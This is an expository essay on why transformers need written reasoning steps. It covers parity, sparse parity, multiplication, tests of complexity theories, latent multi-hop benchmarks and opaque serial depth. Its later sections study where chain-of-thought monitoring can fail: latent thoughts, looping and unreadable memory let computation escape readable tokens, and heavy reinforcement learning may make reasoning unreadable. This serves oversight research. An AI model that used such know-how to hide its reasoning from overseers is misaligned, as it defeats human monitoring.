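Flipping one bit of a long string has only a slight effect on softmax attention, as Hahn showed in 2020. A transformer that computes parity on long strings therefore has to magnify tiny differences. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that it needs either large weights or help from layer normalization, which enlarges vectors whose entries are nearly equal. Their bound is

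C · B ≥ s/√(n log n) − H/n,

where B is the average squared magnification from layer normalization, s is the function's average sensitivity, H is the number of attention heads, and C increases with the size of the weights. For parity, s equals n, so the right-hand side grows almost as fast as √n. For majority it doesn't grow.

This kind of magnification is brittle because a slight change in a very small divisor greatly changes the result. Suppose the correct answers are +1 and −1, and we shift all the weights by a small random amount. Hahn and Rofin proved that if the model is wide compared with its depth, its output on long strings changes by a mean squared amount of at least about 1. For comparison, a model that always answers 0 has a mean squared error of 1. With a smaller shift, the same failure occurs on longer strings.

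Weights that compute parity are therefore isolated, with the error rising steeply around them. Gradient descent, which moves the weights in small steps that reduce the error, is unlikely to reach them. The claim about gradient descent is an argument rather than a theorem, since Hahn and Rofin describe only the error around a solution, not the path training takes. Their proof also covers only encoders in the limit of long inputs.

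Their experiments, on strings of 4 to 30 bits, fit the theory. The solutions for parity became steeper as the strings grew longer, while those for majority stayed orders of magnitude flatter. In 39 successful training runs on 25-bit strings, the steepness jumped when the error dropped. The theory also fits Liu and colleagues' results on 100-bit strings, where the best runs produced models that learned parity without written steps but failed on longer strings.

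Writing down the running result removes the difficulty. Each new result depends only on the previous result and the next input bit, so no step is sensitive to the whole string. Hahn and Rofin found that the solutions stayed flat even at around 300 bits. They point out that expressivity theory can't explain this benefit, because parity is already easy in a single pass by that theory's standards.

### Finding the bits that count

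Most proofs about training use a different version of parity, in which the answer depends on only k of the n bits, always in the same positions, and the learner has to discover which ones. If 32 of 64 bits count, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible choices. A model that has found 31 of the 32 does no better than one that has found none, because the missing bit leaves odd and even equally likely. The error therefore gives almost no information about which way to adjust the model.

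Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that if the number of relevant bits, k, is proportional to the input length, n, and the model trains only on answers, no gradient-based method can learn the task in polynomially many updates from an exponentially large dataset. For datasets of polynomial size, they rule out only certain polynomial numbers of updates. The proof lets an adversary choose a small error in each gradient, whereas errors in real training aren't chosen adversarially. The examples contain enough information to learn the task, because Gaussian elimination can identify the relevant bits from roughly n of them.

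Training on intermediate results makes parity much easier to learn. Kim and Suzuki have the model compute the parity of 16 pairs of the 32 relevant bits, then of 8 pairs of those results, and so on. For each intermediate result, the correct pair of inputs predicts the target perfectly, while all other pairs are nearly useless. If the model receives the correct earlier results during training (teacher forcing), one gradient update is enough. If it has to use its own earlier results, log₂ k updates suffice for k relevant bits, or five for 32, provided that a filter blanks out later results until the earlier ones are reliable.

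These theorems concern a one-layer transformer with several parts fixed in advance. Kim and Suzuki also trained such models more conventionally on 100,000 strings of 64 bits. When 32 of the bits were relevant, the model trained only on answers stopped improving almost at once, and adding layers didn't help. Training on the steps worked with either teacher forcing or the filter. Without at least one of them it failed, because errors in early steps spoiled the later ones.

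*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) measures the benefit of written steps by the number of training examples needed. It proves that a one-layer transformer can express the function, but that training on answers alone takes a number of examples exponential in k, provided the model is small enough and sees each example only a bounded number of times. With written steps, the number is nearly linear in n. In the paper's experiments with 100-bit strings, a one-layer model trained without steps failed to learn the function within its budget of examples once four bits affected the answer, while the same model trained with steps succeeded when 20 to 100 bits did.

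Repeated training on the same data can make up for the missing steps. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the same 10,000 strings up to 1,000 times, nearly all learned the parity of 6 bits out of 20 without writing out steps. Those strings were only about 1% of all possible inputs, so the models hadn't memorized the answers. With written steps, five passes through the data were enough.

More data could even hurt, since a four-layer model learned the task without steps from 50,000 strings but failed with a million. Kim and Suzuki's impossibility result also gets stronger as the dataset grows, because chance correlations in a small dataset make the candidate sets of bits easier to tell apart. Such correlations may also partly explain why the four-layer model succeeded with less data, though Wen and colleagues emphasize that its attention gradually narrowed to a few positions in the successful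 run.

The written steps in these experiments also show which bits matter. If the relevant positions are 1, 2 and 4, the first token in Wen and colleagues' chain is always bit 1, the second is the parity of bits 1 and 2, and the last is the answer. Part of the advantage therefore comes from extra information in the training data, which would help even if the model wrote no steps at test time. Huang and colleagues note that these proofs concern tasks in TC0, which a transformer could in principle solve without steps. They describe their own theorem about tracking permutations as the first to show that gradient descent can learn an NC1-complete task with written steps.

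### Room to write is not enough

The failing model in Kim and Suzuki's experiment produced 30 intermediate values before its answer, but the training loss depended only on the answer, and the model never learned to use those values.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose a general explanation for such failures in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*. They define the *globality degree* of a task as the smallest number of input tokens that, together with how often each token occurs, give non-negligible information about the answer. For the parity of k hidden bits in an n-bit input, with k at most n/2, the degree is k. They conjecture that a transformer trained from scratch can efficiently learn to beat chance if and only if the degree stays constant as inputs grow.

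Measured by globality, the parity of a whole string is easy, because the token counts already include the number of 1s. Globality therefore explains why it is hard to find a hidden set of bits, but not why it is hard to use every bit of a long string, which Hahn and Rofin's sensitivity explains.

In another example from Abbe and colleagues, rooms joined by corridors form either one ring of 2n rooms or two separate rings of n, and the task is to determine whether two given rooms are connected. Any n − 1 corridors look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. A model with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task for n of 7 or more within 100,000 updates, each on 512 fresh examples. The general problem probably lies outside TC0, but three rounds of doubling would cover seven corridors, so a lack of depth is unlikely to be the cause of the failure.

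Abbe and colleagues proved the negative half of their conjecture for a variant with three rings. The proof still holds if the model can write polynomially many tokens before answering, as long as training grades only the answer. Prescribing the content of the steps reduces the globality degree, from k to 2 if the model writes the running parity, and from at least n to 3 if it lists the rooms while walking around a ring. In experiments, models learned the ring task easily with such steps.

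All of this applies to models trained from scratch. Pretraining text contains many worked solutions, so a pretrained language model may already produce useful steps before anyone rewards its answers.

Models can also learn the right steps but fail to apply them to longer problems. A model trained on walks of six corridors failed on walks of twelve in a network of the same size. Abbe and colleagues fixed this by hiding every step but the latest from the model, so that it learned one update rule and reused it. With the same technique, a model trained on parity for strings of up to 30 bits could handle strings of 50 to 55 bits.

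### Why ordinary training fails at multiplication

Multiplication is in TC0 too, and its difficulty is easier to locate because some digits of a product are much harder than others. In 8,331 × 5,015, the last digit depends only on 1 × 5. The thousands digit needs four products, 1 × 5 + 3 × 0 + 3 × 1 + 8 × 5 = 48, plus a carry of 1 from the columns to the right. That makes 49, so the digit is 9 with 4 to carry.

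Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers from scratch to multiply four-digit numbers, writing the answer from its last digit to its first. Trained on questions and answers alone, a two-layer model got about 1% of products right and a twelve-layer model did no better, though both got around 80% of individual digits right. The two-layer model quickly learned the last two digits and the first one, and later the hundreds digit, but never the four in the middle.

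The same two-layer architecture reached 100% when training began with written steps and gradually removed them. Bai and colleagues found that each attention head in the first layer of this model picks out a pair of digits and stores information about their product at some position in the text. The second layer then collects the products needed for the next digit of the answer. A linear probe could recover the column total, such as the 49 above, much more accurately from this model than from the one that failed.

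To test whether the model had failed because it hadn't learned the column total, Bai and colleagues added the total as a training target. While learning to give answers, the model also had to predict the total from the output of two second-layer attention heads. It reached 99% accuracy, although neither its training text nor its output contained intermediate steps. It still needs eight forward passes to write the answer, one for each of the answer's eight tokens.

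Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training fails to find the long-range dependencies that multiplication requires. Wei (2026) replies in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that multiplication has no inherent long-range dependency. Wei arranges the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid and trains a network with 321 parameters to update each cell from its immediate neighbors. The network trained on 2- to 6-bit numbers and made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits. Transformers given the same grid learned the individual updates but failed when they had to apply them repeatedly.

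This shows that input layout and architecture matter a great deal, but it isn't evidence that multiplication is easy to learn without steps. The grid already contains all the digit products. The network then needs slightly more than n rounds of updates for n-bit numbers, and it learned from correct examples of individual rounds. Wei also cites more relevant work by Qiu and colleagues, who raised a transformer's accuracy on direct multiplication of five-digit numbers from 0% to 99.9% by combining techniques like those Wei lists: reversing the answer's digits, adding depth, starting with short numbers and balancing the training data.

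### Taking the steps away

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) introduced the method of gradual removal in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. They first trained a model to write out long multiplication in full. They then repeatedly deleted a few tokens from the start of the written working and continued training, until the model went straight from the question to the answer. Their main model was GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter model from 2019.

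| Digits in each number | With written steps | Direct answer, ordinary training | Direct answer, after gradual removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

For nine-digit numbers, the written working was typically 246 tokens long. Without it, the model was 11 times faster and almost as accurate, which gives developers a practical reason to train this way.

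Deleting 16 tokens per epoch worked less well than deleting 8, and deleting from the end of the working worked less well than deleting from the start. With eleven-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small still needed some of its steps, but its accuracy stayed above 70% when enough had been removed to make it four times as fast as with the full working.

On the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, gradually removing the written steps during training helped one model much more than another. Mistral 7B solved 38% of the problems after ordinary training on direct answers, 51% after gradual removal and 68% with written steps. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, improved only from 28% to 31%, compared with 74% with written steps. Deng and colleagues attribute incomplete removal to limited model capacity, but these figures don't show whether the limit is capacity or the training method.

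Scale can also reduce the need for steps. Deng and colleagues cite MathGLM, a family of models trained to give direct answers. Its accuracy on five-digit multiplication rose from 56% with 100 million parameters to 90% with 2 billion. So although Bai and colleagues' twelve-layer model did no better than their two-layer one, a larger model might still learn multiplication from answers alone.

Whether GPT-2 Small needs written steps for nine-digit multiplication depends on how it is trained. After ordinary training it fails completely without them, but when the steps are removed gradually during training, the same architecture does almost as well without them. Someone relying on the fact that multiplication is in TC0 would have underestimated the need for steps after ordinary training and could not have predicted the difference between the two recipes. Training may also be the cause when a model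 fails without steps at a task thought to lie outside TC0, if the problem is small enough that the model has the layers for a parallel method. A different recipe might then remove the need for steps.

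## How well the theorems predict what real models do

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) checked directly whether a theory of the architecture can predict where models will fail. They took seven theories of what a transformer can do in one forward pass, worked out which of 19 tasks should be easy or hard under each theory, and compared these predictions with the performance of trained models.

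### Seven theories and 19 tasks

Under two of the theories, a task is easy if it belongs to a particular circuit class (AC0 in one, TC0 in the other) and hard if it doesn't. The other five use different criteria.

- *Star-free languages* are the patterns that a masked transformer with unique hard attention and no position encodings can recognize. They can specify which symbols must come before which, but they can't count in cycles, so parity is hard.
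- *C-RASP* is the counting language from Kraus and colleagues' proofs. Every C-RASP program translates into a softmax transformer, so C-RASP is a lower limit on what transformers can compute, whereas TC0 is an upper limit.
- *Massively parallel computation* (MPC) treats the positions in a text as machines in a data center. Each machine does unlimited computation on its small share of the data, and the machines then exchange messages of limited size. A task is easy if a fixed number of rounds is enough at every input length.
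- *BAPO* is the constant-bandwidth model that Tomlinson and colleagues used to prove lower bounds on written steps. A task is easy if a fixed amount of information from the earlier part of the text is enough at every input length.
- *Sensitivity* is Hahn and Rofin's theory of what training can find. A task is hard if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length. The theory applies to only nine of the tasks.

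In several of the tasks, the model must decide whether all the bits in a string are 1, whether most are, or whether the number of 1s is odd. In others, it must find the symbol at a given position, or combine two or three bits whose positions are either given in the question or have to be learned in training. The remaining tasks are adding binary numbers, listing which brackets can legally come next in a nested sequence, answering questions about a network of one-way corridors, and *k-hop induction*. In k-hop induction, the model starts at the last symbol, goes back to the previous occurrence of that symbol, and moves one place to the right. It does this k times, starting each hop from the symbol it has just reached. In the string "b a c b", one hop leads from the final b to the first b and then to a.

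Altabaa and colleagues ran three experiments. They rescaled accuracy so that always giving the most common answer scores 0% and answering everything correctly scores 100%, and they set the pass mark at 90%. For a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, passing requires 95% raw accuracy.

1. They trained four-layer transformers on up to 65,536 examples and tested them on new inputs of the same size. A task was easy if any run passed at the largest size, 256.
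2. They trained transformers on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256, with 27 combinations of model size and position encoding. A task was easy if any single trained model passed at every size.
3. They gave the tasks to GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off, using 128 questions at each size. A task was easy if any of these models passed at size 128.

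The table shows how many predictions were correct. The last row is a baseline that labels every task hard, scored on the same outcomes as the theories.

| Theory | Tasks rated easy | Same size (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | Language models (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 8 | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | 13 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | 17 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | 7 | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | 17 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
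| BAPO | 13 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| "Everything is hard" | 0 | 11 | 10 | 15 |

C-RASP made more correct predictions than the other theories in all three experiments. But for language models, simply predicting that every task is hard was more accurate than any of the theories, and it was more accurate than TC0 in all three experiments.

### Where TC0 went wrong

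Predictions based on TC0 were wrong only when they overestimated what the models could do. No model solved a task predicted to be hard, but the small transformers in the first experiment failed at nine tasks predicted to be easy, including parity, binary addition and two-hop induction.

This test is arguably unfair to the circuit bound, since TC0 is only an upper limit. Altabaa and colleagues acknowledge this, and count problems in TC0 as "easy" to see whether the class matches what models do. The argument about reasoning tokens depends only on the "hard" predictions. Two predictions based on TC0 are of this kind, one for deciding whether two rooms are connected by one-way corridors and one for two-way corridors, and both were correct in every experiment.

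Those two failures are still weak evidence about sequential work. The small transformers failed on networks of just eight rooms, where no route needs more than seven corridors. They also failed to learn whether a given corridor was on the list, which takes a single lookup. When the researchers put the question before the list and labeled every corridor during training, the models learned the lookup at every size except 128, where the best run scored 87%. So the architecture could do the lookup, but ordinary training had failed to teach it. The architecture may also be able to find short routes, even though ordinary training didn't teach it to.

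A theory can also be right about parity for the wrong reason. Four of the theories predict that parity is hard, and the small transformers did fail to learn it. But on eight-bit strings, they got only 50% to 59% of their own training examples right. There are just 256 such strings, so a limit on what transformers can compute for long inputs can't explain the failure. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that sensitivity comes closest to the real mechanism. How hard parity is to learn also depends on the training budget. Each of these runs had 2,048 updates, and Liu and colleagues' best runs did learn parity on 100-bit sequences.

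C-RASP's mistakes are easier to explain, because it works only by counting and can't look things up by content as attention does. One-hop induction and finding the symbol at a given position are therefore hard by C-RASP's measure, although small transformers learned both. Altabaa and colleagues proved that this restriction can make programs exponentially larger. For one family of lookup tasks with a parameter m, a single softmax attention head needs a width proportional to m, while a C-RASP program needs a size of at least about 2ᵐ/m. Ignoring constant factors, m = 20 gives a width of 20 and a program size of at least roughly 50,000.

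C-RASP's prediction that unlimited nesting of a single bracket type is easy also has weak support. It counts as correct on longer inputs only because one run out of 135 succeeded.

The language models had different strengths from the small transformers. At size 128 they could reliably tell whether all bits were 1 and whether a corridor was on the list, but could do little else. They failed at majority and at naming the symbol in a given position, both of which the small transformers had learned. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to size 128 but still had trouble with binary addition, partly because some responses ran out of tokens. This need for reasoning is specific to the models. TC0 would not have predicted it for majority, which a single attention head can compute. Majority is hard under BAPO, but the position lookup is not. The newest of the five models, GPT-5.4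 mini, dates from March 2026, so these results may not hold for the strongest current models.

### Written steps on ordinary tasks

Everyday benchmarks don't belong to a family of problems with a growing input length, so circuit classes don't directly predict how models perform on them. In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), Sprague and colleagues found that chain of thought helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning, and much less elsewhere. Such an accuracy gain shows that chain of thought helps, but a particular model needs it only for problems that it can't solve without the steps.

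The pattern loosely matches the theory, since calculation produces intermediate results and recalling a fact does not. But the TC0 bound would not have predicted it, because basic arithmetic is in TC0 and a school word problem combines only a few operations.

Current models can answer many such questions without written steps. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the company's most capable broadly deployed model when it was released in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) compares it with GPT-5.5 on 37 benchmarks without reasoning tokens. Some of the results follow, with the number of questions for Astra and the percentage of correct answers.

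| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM1k) | 1,205 | 84 | 97 |
| Competition math | 897 | 39 | 77 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 188 | 64 | 89 |
| Abstract grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 413 | 28 | 92 |
| Harder grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 161 | 1 | 55 |
| Chains of up to ten lookups | 1,000 | 63 | 100 |
| Chess puzzles | 900 | 34 | 78 |
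| Sudoku | 534 | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen, a number puzzle with arithmetic clues | 219 | 3 | 15 |

Across all 37 benchmarks, the average gain was 19.5 percentage points. Astra solved 77% of the competition problems without written steps, so it needs them for at most 23%. That 23% includes both problems that it could solve with steps and problems that it couldn't solve at all.

The post also estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.5 the estimate is 3 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under a minute to about an hour. Astra's time horizon is harder to estimate because it scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. The usual method gives 2.5 hours for questions with short answers, but with an upper limit far beyond the longest tasks in the set. To compensate, the post adds ten imaginary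 benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumes that Astra would fail all of them. This lowers the estimate to 19 minutes, and the post gives a final range of 8 minutes to an hour. One commenter objects that nobody knows whether Astra would score zero on two-hour tasks. The increase over GPT-5.5 is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the assumed zero scores.

A single horizon also doesn't show how much a model's results differ between benchmarks. Among the benchmarks that gave usable estimates, Astra's horizon ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for a test of spotting sabotage in another AI's actions. Human working time measures total work, much of which a transformer can do in parallel, so a task that takes a person a long time may need few sequential steps.

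Circuit classes don't account for these differences either. On boards of growing size, Sudoku is NP-complete and chess is EXPTIME-complete, which is at least as hard. Yet Astra solved 78% of the chess puzzles and only 31% of the Sudokus. The chess puzzles may have been easier, since Astra's estimated horizon is between one and two minutes for both. Both benchmarks also use boards of a fixed size, and the classes imply nothing about those.

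In *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) probed models' internal vectors for signs of reasoning the models had not yet written. The results suggest that the models planned only a short way ahead. This fits the idea that these particular models need written steps on longer tasks, but the study appeared in February 2026, before Astra's release.

### Chains of facts in a single pass

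Multi-hop questions test sequential work more directly, because the model can't start the second lookup until it has the result of the first. An example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?"

The main difficulty in designing such tests is ruling out shortcuts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) excludes questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) instead chains unrelated facts, such as ages at death, atomic numbers and prizewinners, and keeps the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer below 5%.

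| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from runs with filler tokens. Without filler tokens, the models scored 17% and 46% on two hops. No model did much better than chance on four hops. The Gemini result is less certain than the others because the model's reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt counted any response that contained reasoning as wrong, but the interface may occasionally have hidden some reasoning.

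These results contradict Leo Gao's January 2023 hypothesis that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without written steps. His test question asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered it correctly in all 128 attempts.

Astra can follow longer chains. For *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026), Subramani wrote 24 questions and collected 540 answers each from Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every answer. One group of questions starts from a capital whose airport is named after an inventor, and asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The questions differ in how they identify the capital.

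| How the question identifies the capital | Answers per model | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 20 | 30% | 100% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 50 | 0% | 70% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 50 | 4% | 62% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0% | 20% |

Each row adds a link to the chain, and Astra's accuracy falls as the chain gets longer, although the difference between 70% and 62% could be due to chance. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are obscure, and Sol's at two or three. The study is informal, with few questions and no error bars. But Subramani invented many of the questions for the test, so Astra is unlikely to have memorized their answers.

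All of these failures show a model-specific need for reasoning tokens. Circuit classes could not have predicted where the failures begin, because the task is in AC0 for any fixed number of hops through a fixed collection of facts, whether that number is two or five.

The complexity classes do predict one comparison correctly. Greenblatt also asked models to add up the answers to several separate questions, which they can look up in parallel. Models did better at this than at chains with the same number of facts, though by less than Greenblatt had expected. If the number of facts grows without limit, adding them up is in TC0, while following a chain of lookups is complete for L and so probably not in TC0.

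### Lack of capacity or lack of training

When a model fails without written steps, the cause can be too few layers or its training, so failures are harder to interpret than successes. Astra's perfect score on chains of up to ten lookups shows that its architecture doesn't need written steps for chains like those. GPT-5.5 scored 63%, and either cause could explain its errors.

One of Greenblatt's controls helps separate the two. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 when it had to recall the facts. Greenblatt then gave it a table for each hop, such as a list of Nobel Prize winners by year, so that every fact was in the prompt. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, Opus 4.5 made no mistakes on two or three hops and got more than 75% of four-hop questions right. It therefore has enough layers for at least three dependent lookups in a text. But recalling a fact from the weights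 may take more layers than finding it in a table, so the control doesn't rule out a shortage of depth.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) changed what models learned while keeping the architecture fixed. They trained models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o, on fictional facts and then asked two-hop questions about them. The models could combine the facts when they wrote out steps. Without steps, they could do so if the two facts had appeared together in training or were in the prompt, but otherwise failed completely. A plausible reason is that layers run in a fixed order, so if a model stores the second fact in an early layer, that layer has already run by the time the first lookup is finished.

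A later version of the study, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, explains why this mattered for safety. If models couldn't make even two hops without writing out the steps, that would be evidence that the complex reasoning behind serious harm also has to be written down. The newer results undermine the premise that models can't make two hops without writing, at least for facts learned in pretraining.

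Subramani suspects that looping explains part of Astra's improvement. Repeating layers would give the model another chance to retrieve facts stored in early layers and let it pass back far more information than a single token can hold. OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence, but Subramani doesn't accept that explanation without a specific mechanism. OpenAI's chief scientist has stated that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, a large increase in depth doesn't explain the improvement. The same circuit bound applies to both models if the number of loops is fixed.

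Isolating capacity requires varying the number of layers while keeping the training the same. Merrill and Sabharwal did this for the cups, and their construction came close to predicting how many extra layers a longer list requires. That success is more precise than any in the comparison of seven theories. The prediction came from counting the layers that a known parallel algorithm needs for this one task, and could not have been derived from the task's circuit class alone. Outside researchers can't run the same experiment on Astra because they would have to retrain it with fewer layers.

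## Opaque serial depth and what necessity says about reading a model's reasoning

Outside researchers can't retrain Astra with fewer layers, but anyone who knows a model's architecture can estimate how many operations it can perform in sequence before it writes a token. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed such a measure, called *opaque serial depth*. Unlike TC0 or NC1, it gives a number for a single model at a specific context length.

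### Counting the longest unwritten path

Circuit depth counts only the work that has to happen in sequence. It is a property of the function a network computes, regardless of how the designers divided the work into layers. Counting layers would be simpler, but "layer" has no agreed meaning. Normalization might or might not count as one, and an attention layer arguably does more than a matrix multiplication.

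The circuits in this definition carry numbers of fixed precision instead of bits. A gate may apply an operation such as addition, multiplication or maximum to two numbers, or a piecewise smooth function to one. For a network f with S parameters,

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of the length of P),

where C ranges over all circuits that compute f and have a size polynomial in S. The size limit is there to exclude lookup tables.

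A model that writes text runs many times, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the whole run as one large circuit, with a copy of the network for every token. They mark some nodes as interpretable, typically the prompt and the written tokens. Each marked node u is a function f_u of the marked nodes before it, and the opaque serial depth is the largest Depth(f_u). For an ordinary transformer, this is the depth of one forward pass at the longest context, because every pass takes tokens as input and outputs one.

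Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a real network. But the depth of any circuit that computes the same function is an upper bound on the minimum, and the network's code describes one such circuit. The method adds up the depths of the operations along that circuit's longest path. Applying a function to each number separately has depth 1, while adding n numbers in pairs has depth log₂ n, rounded up. In a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output, the first layer multiplies and applies its activation function, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies, adds four products in two rounds and applies the function again, for a depth of 4. The output multiplies and adds, for a depth of 3, which brings the total to 9.

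Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model from Google, has 26 layers. Twenty-two attend to only the last 512 tokens and require 169 operations each. The other four attend to the whole context, up to 32,768 tokens, and require 181 each. Reading the input and choosing the output add 48, for a total of 4,490 operations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation for three larger models and wrote a program that derives a bound from a model's code.

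| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The program takes seconds instead of hours, but its bounds are about 28% higher because it misses some ways to reduce the count. For example, it may count adding a constant as a separate step when the constant could be included in the preceding sum. Context length has little effect. Doubling it adds 20 operations for the 27B model.

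The program also gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues took this as a sign that such models are shallower than dense ones like Gemma 3 12B, but their example had only 28 layers and a 512-token context, while Gemma had 48 layers and a 128,000-token context. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern for Gemma 4, with a bound of 21,235 for the 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for the 31-billion-parameter model.

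### Designs that lengthen the path

How fast opaque depth grows depends on where a model can send results it hasn't written down. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the width, and K the number of latent thoughts.

| Design | Where unwritten results can go | Opaque depth grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Up through the layers | L · (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent layers in place of attention | Up, and from each token to the next | (L + T) · log D |
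| Continuous latent thoughts | Back to the first layer after every thought | K · L · (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable memory kept between sessions | From one session into the next | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

With 1,000 latent thoughts, a model like Gemma 3 27B would go from a bound of 11,662 to about 11.7 million.

The formula for recurrent layers gives a worst case. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Mamba, a recurrent design, has an equivalent parallel form that adds only a logarithmic factor to the depth. They therefore count Mamba models as only moderately deeper than comparable transformers, even though Mamba usually runs one token at a time.

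In a looped transformer, running the whole stack k times per token multiplies the depth by k. Some looped designs also save memory by letting different loops share stored results. An early loop at one token can then read a late loop's results from the previous token, so a chain of computation can continue through the whole text without passing through a written word. Opaque depth in these designs grows in proportion to the number of tokens, even if each token gets only a few loops.

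### What counts as readable

Opaque serial depth depends heavily on which nodes count as interpretable. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, drafts a block of text all at once and revises it up to 48 times. Between revisions, it passes along the draft and, for each position, a vector that blends the most likely tokens. Engels and colleagues calculated a bound of 608,016 if these vectors are opaque and 23,571 if they are readable. The second figure is only 1.1 times the bound for the ordinary Gemma 4 model that DiffusionGemma is based on.

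To test which figure is fairer, they removed from each vector the information about tokens with a probability below 3%. The model did as well as before on their benchmarks, and the remaining tokens were mostly guesses at the final text at or near that position. This is good evidence that the vectors in this model are readable. Engels and colleagues warn that a differently trained model could use such vectors much more opaquely.

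Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a node is readable. The first is to test whether people can use it to answer questions about what the model is doing. The second is to look at how it was trained, because if it was trained mainly to imitate human text, its contents should mean roughly what they appear to mean. The reasoning tokens of current models are probably readable by this second standard, but much heavier reinforcement learning could change that.

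Sheffield and colleagues, at the nonprofit Redwood Research, replaced this judgment with a fixed rule in work they first published in September 2026. A node counts as a readable bottleneck, or "natural-language-rooted", if it meets three conditions:

- The model learned to produce human-understandable output there during pretraining. Code and images count as well as prose.
- The node can output only tokens that got their meaning in this way, apart from a few special markers.
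- Nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as a code for some other type of data, such as its own internal vectors.

They also exclude any node through which training sends gradients back to earlier computation, because those gradients would tune the tokens like ordinary internal values. They call the resulting measure NLS depth.

| | Google DeepMind's measure | NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
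| What one gate may do | A simple operation on two numbers, or a function of one | Any function of two 32-bit values |
| Largest circuit allowed | Polynomial in the number of parameters | 10²⁶ gates |
| Tokens after heavy reinforcement learning | May stop counting as readable | Still count as readable |
| Weighted blends of tokens | Readable if training is unchanged | Opaque |
| Bound for Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 1,954 |

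A polynomial limit on size constrains only a family of ever larger networks, so it sets no definite limit on a single network, just as TC0 sets no threshold for a single model. The limit of 10²⁶ gates solves this problem, but the number is somewhat arbitrary.

The rule about reinforcement learning lets a developer calculate NLS depth from the architecture and training plan before training starts. The tradeoff is that NLS depth stays the same even if training turns the model's reasoning into gibberish. Low NLS depth therefore means that long chains pass through tokens that started out as human language, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can still read them.

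### One model, several numbers

Gemma 3 1B gets a lower bound under NLS depth because the more flexible gates allow more efficient circuits. Two of the model's 16-bit numbers fit into one 32-bit value, so a single gate can combine four numbers. Several simple operations can merge into one gate, and normalization can run alongside the matrix multiplications. Each short-range layer then costs 73, each full-range layer 79 and the output 32:

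22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954.

For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a context of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

NLS depth ≈ L · (4·⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

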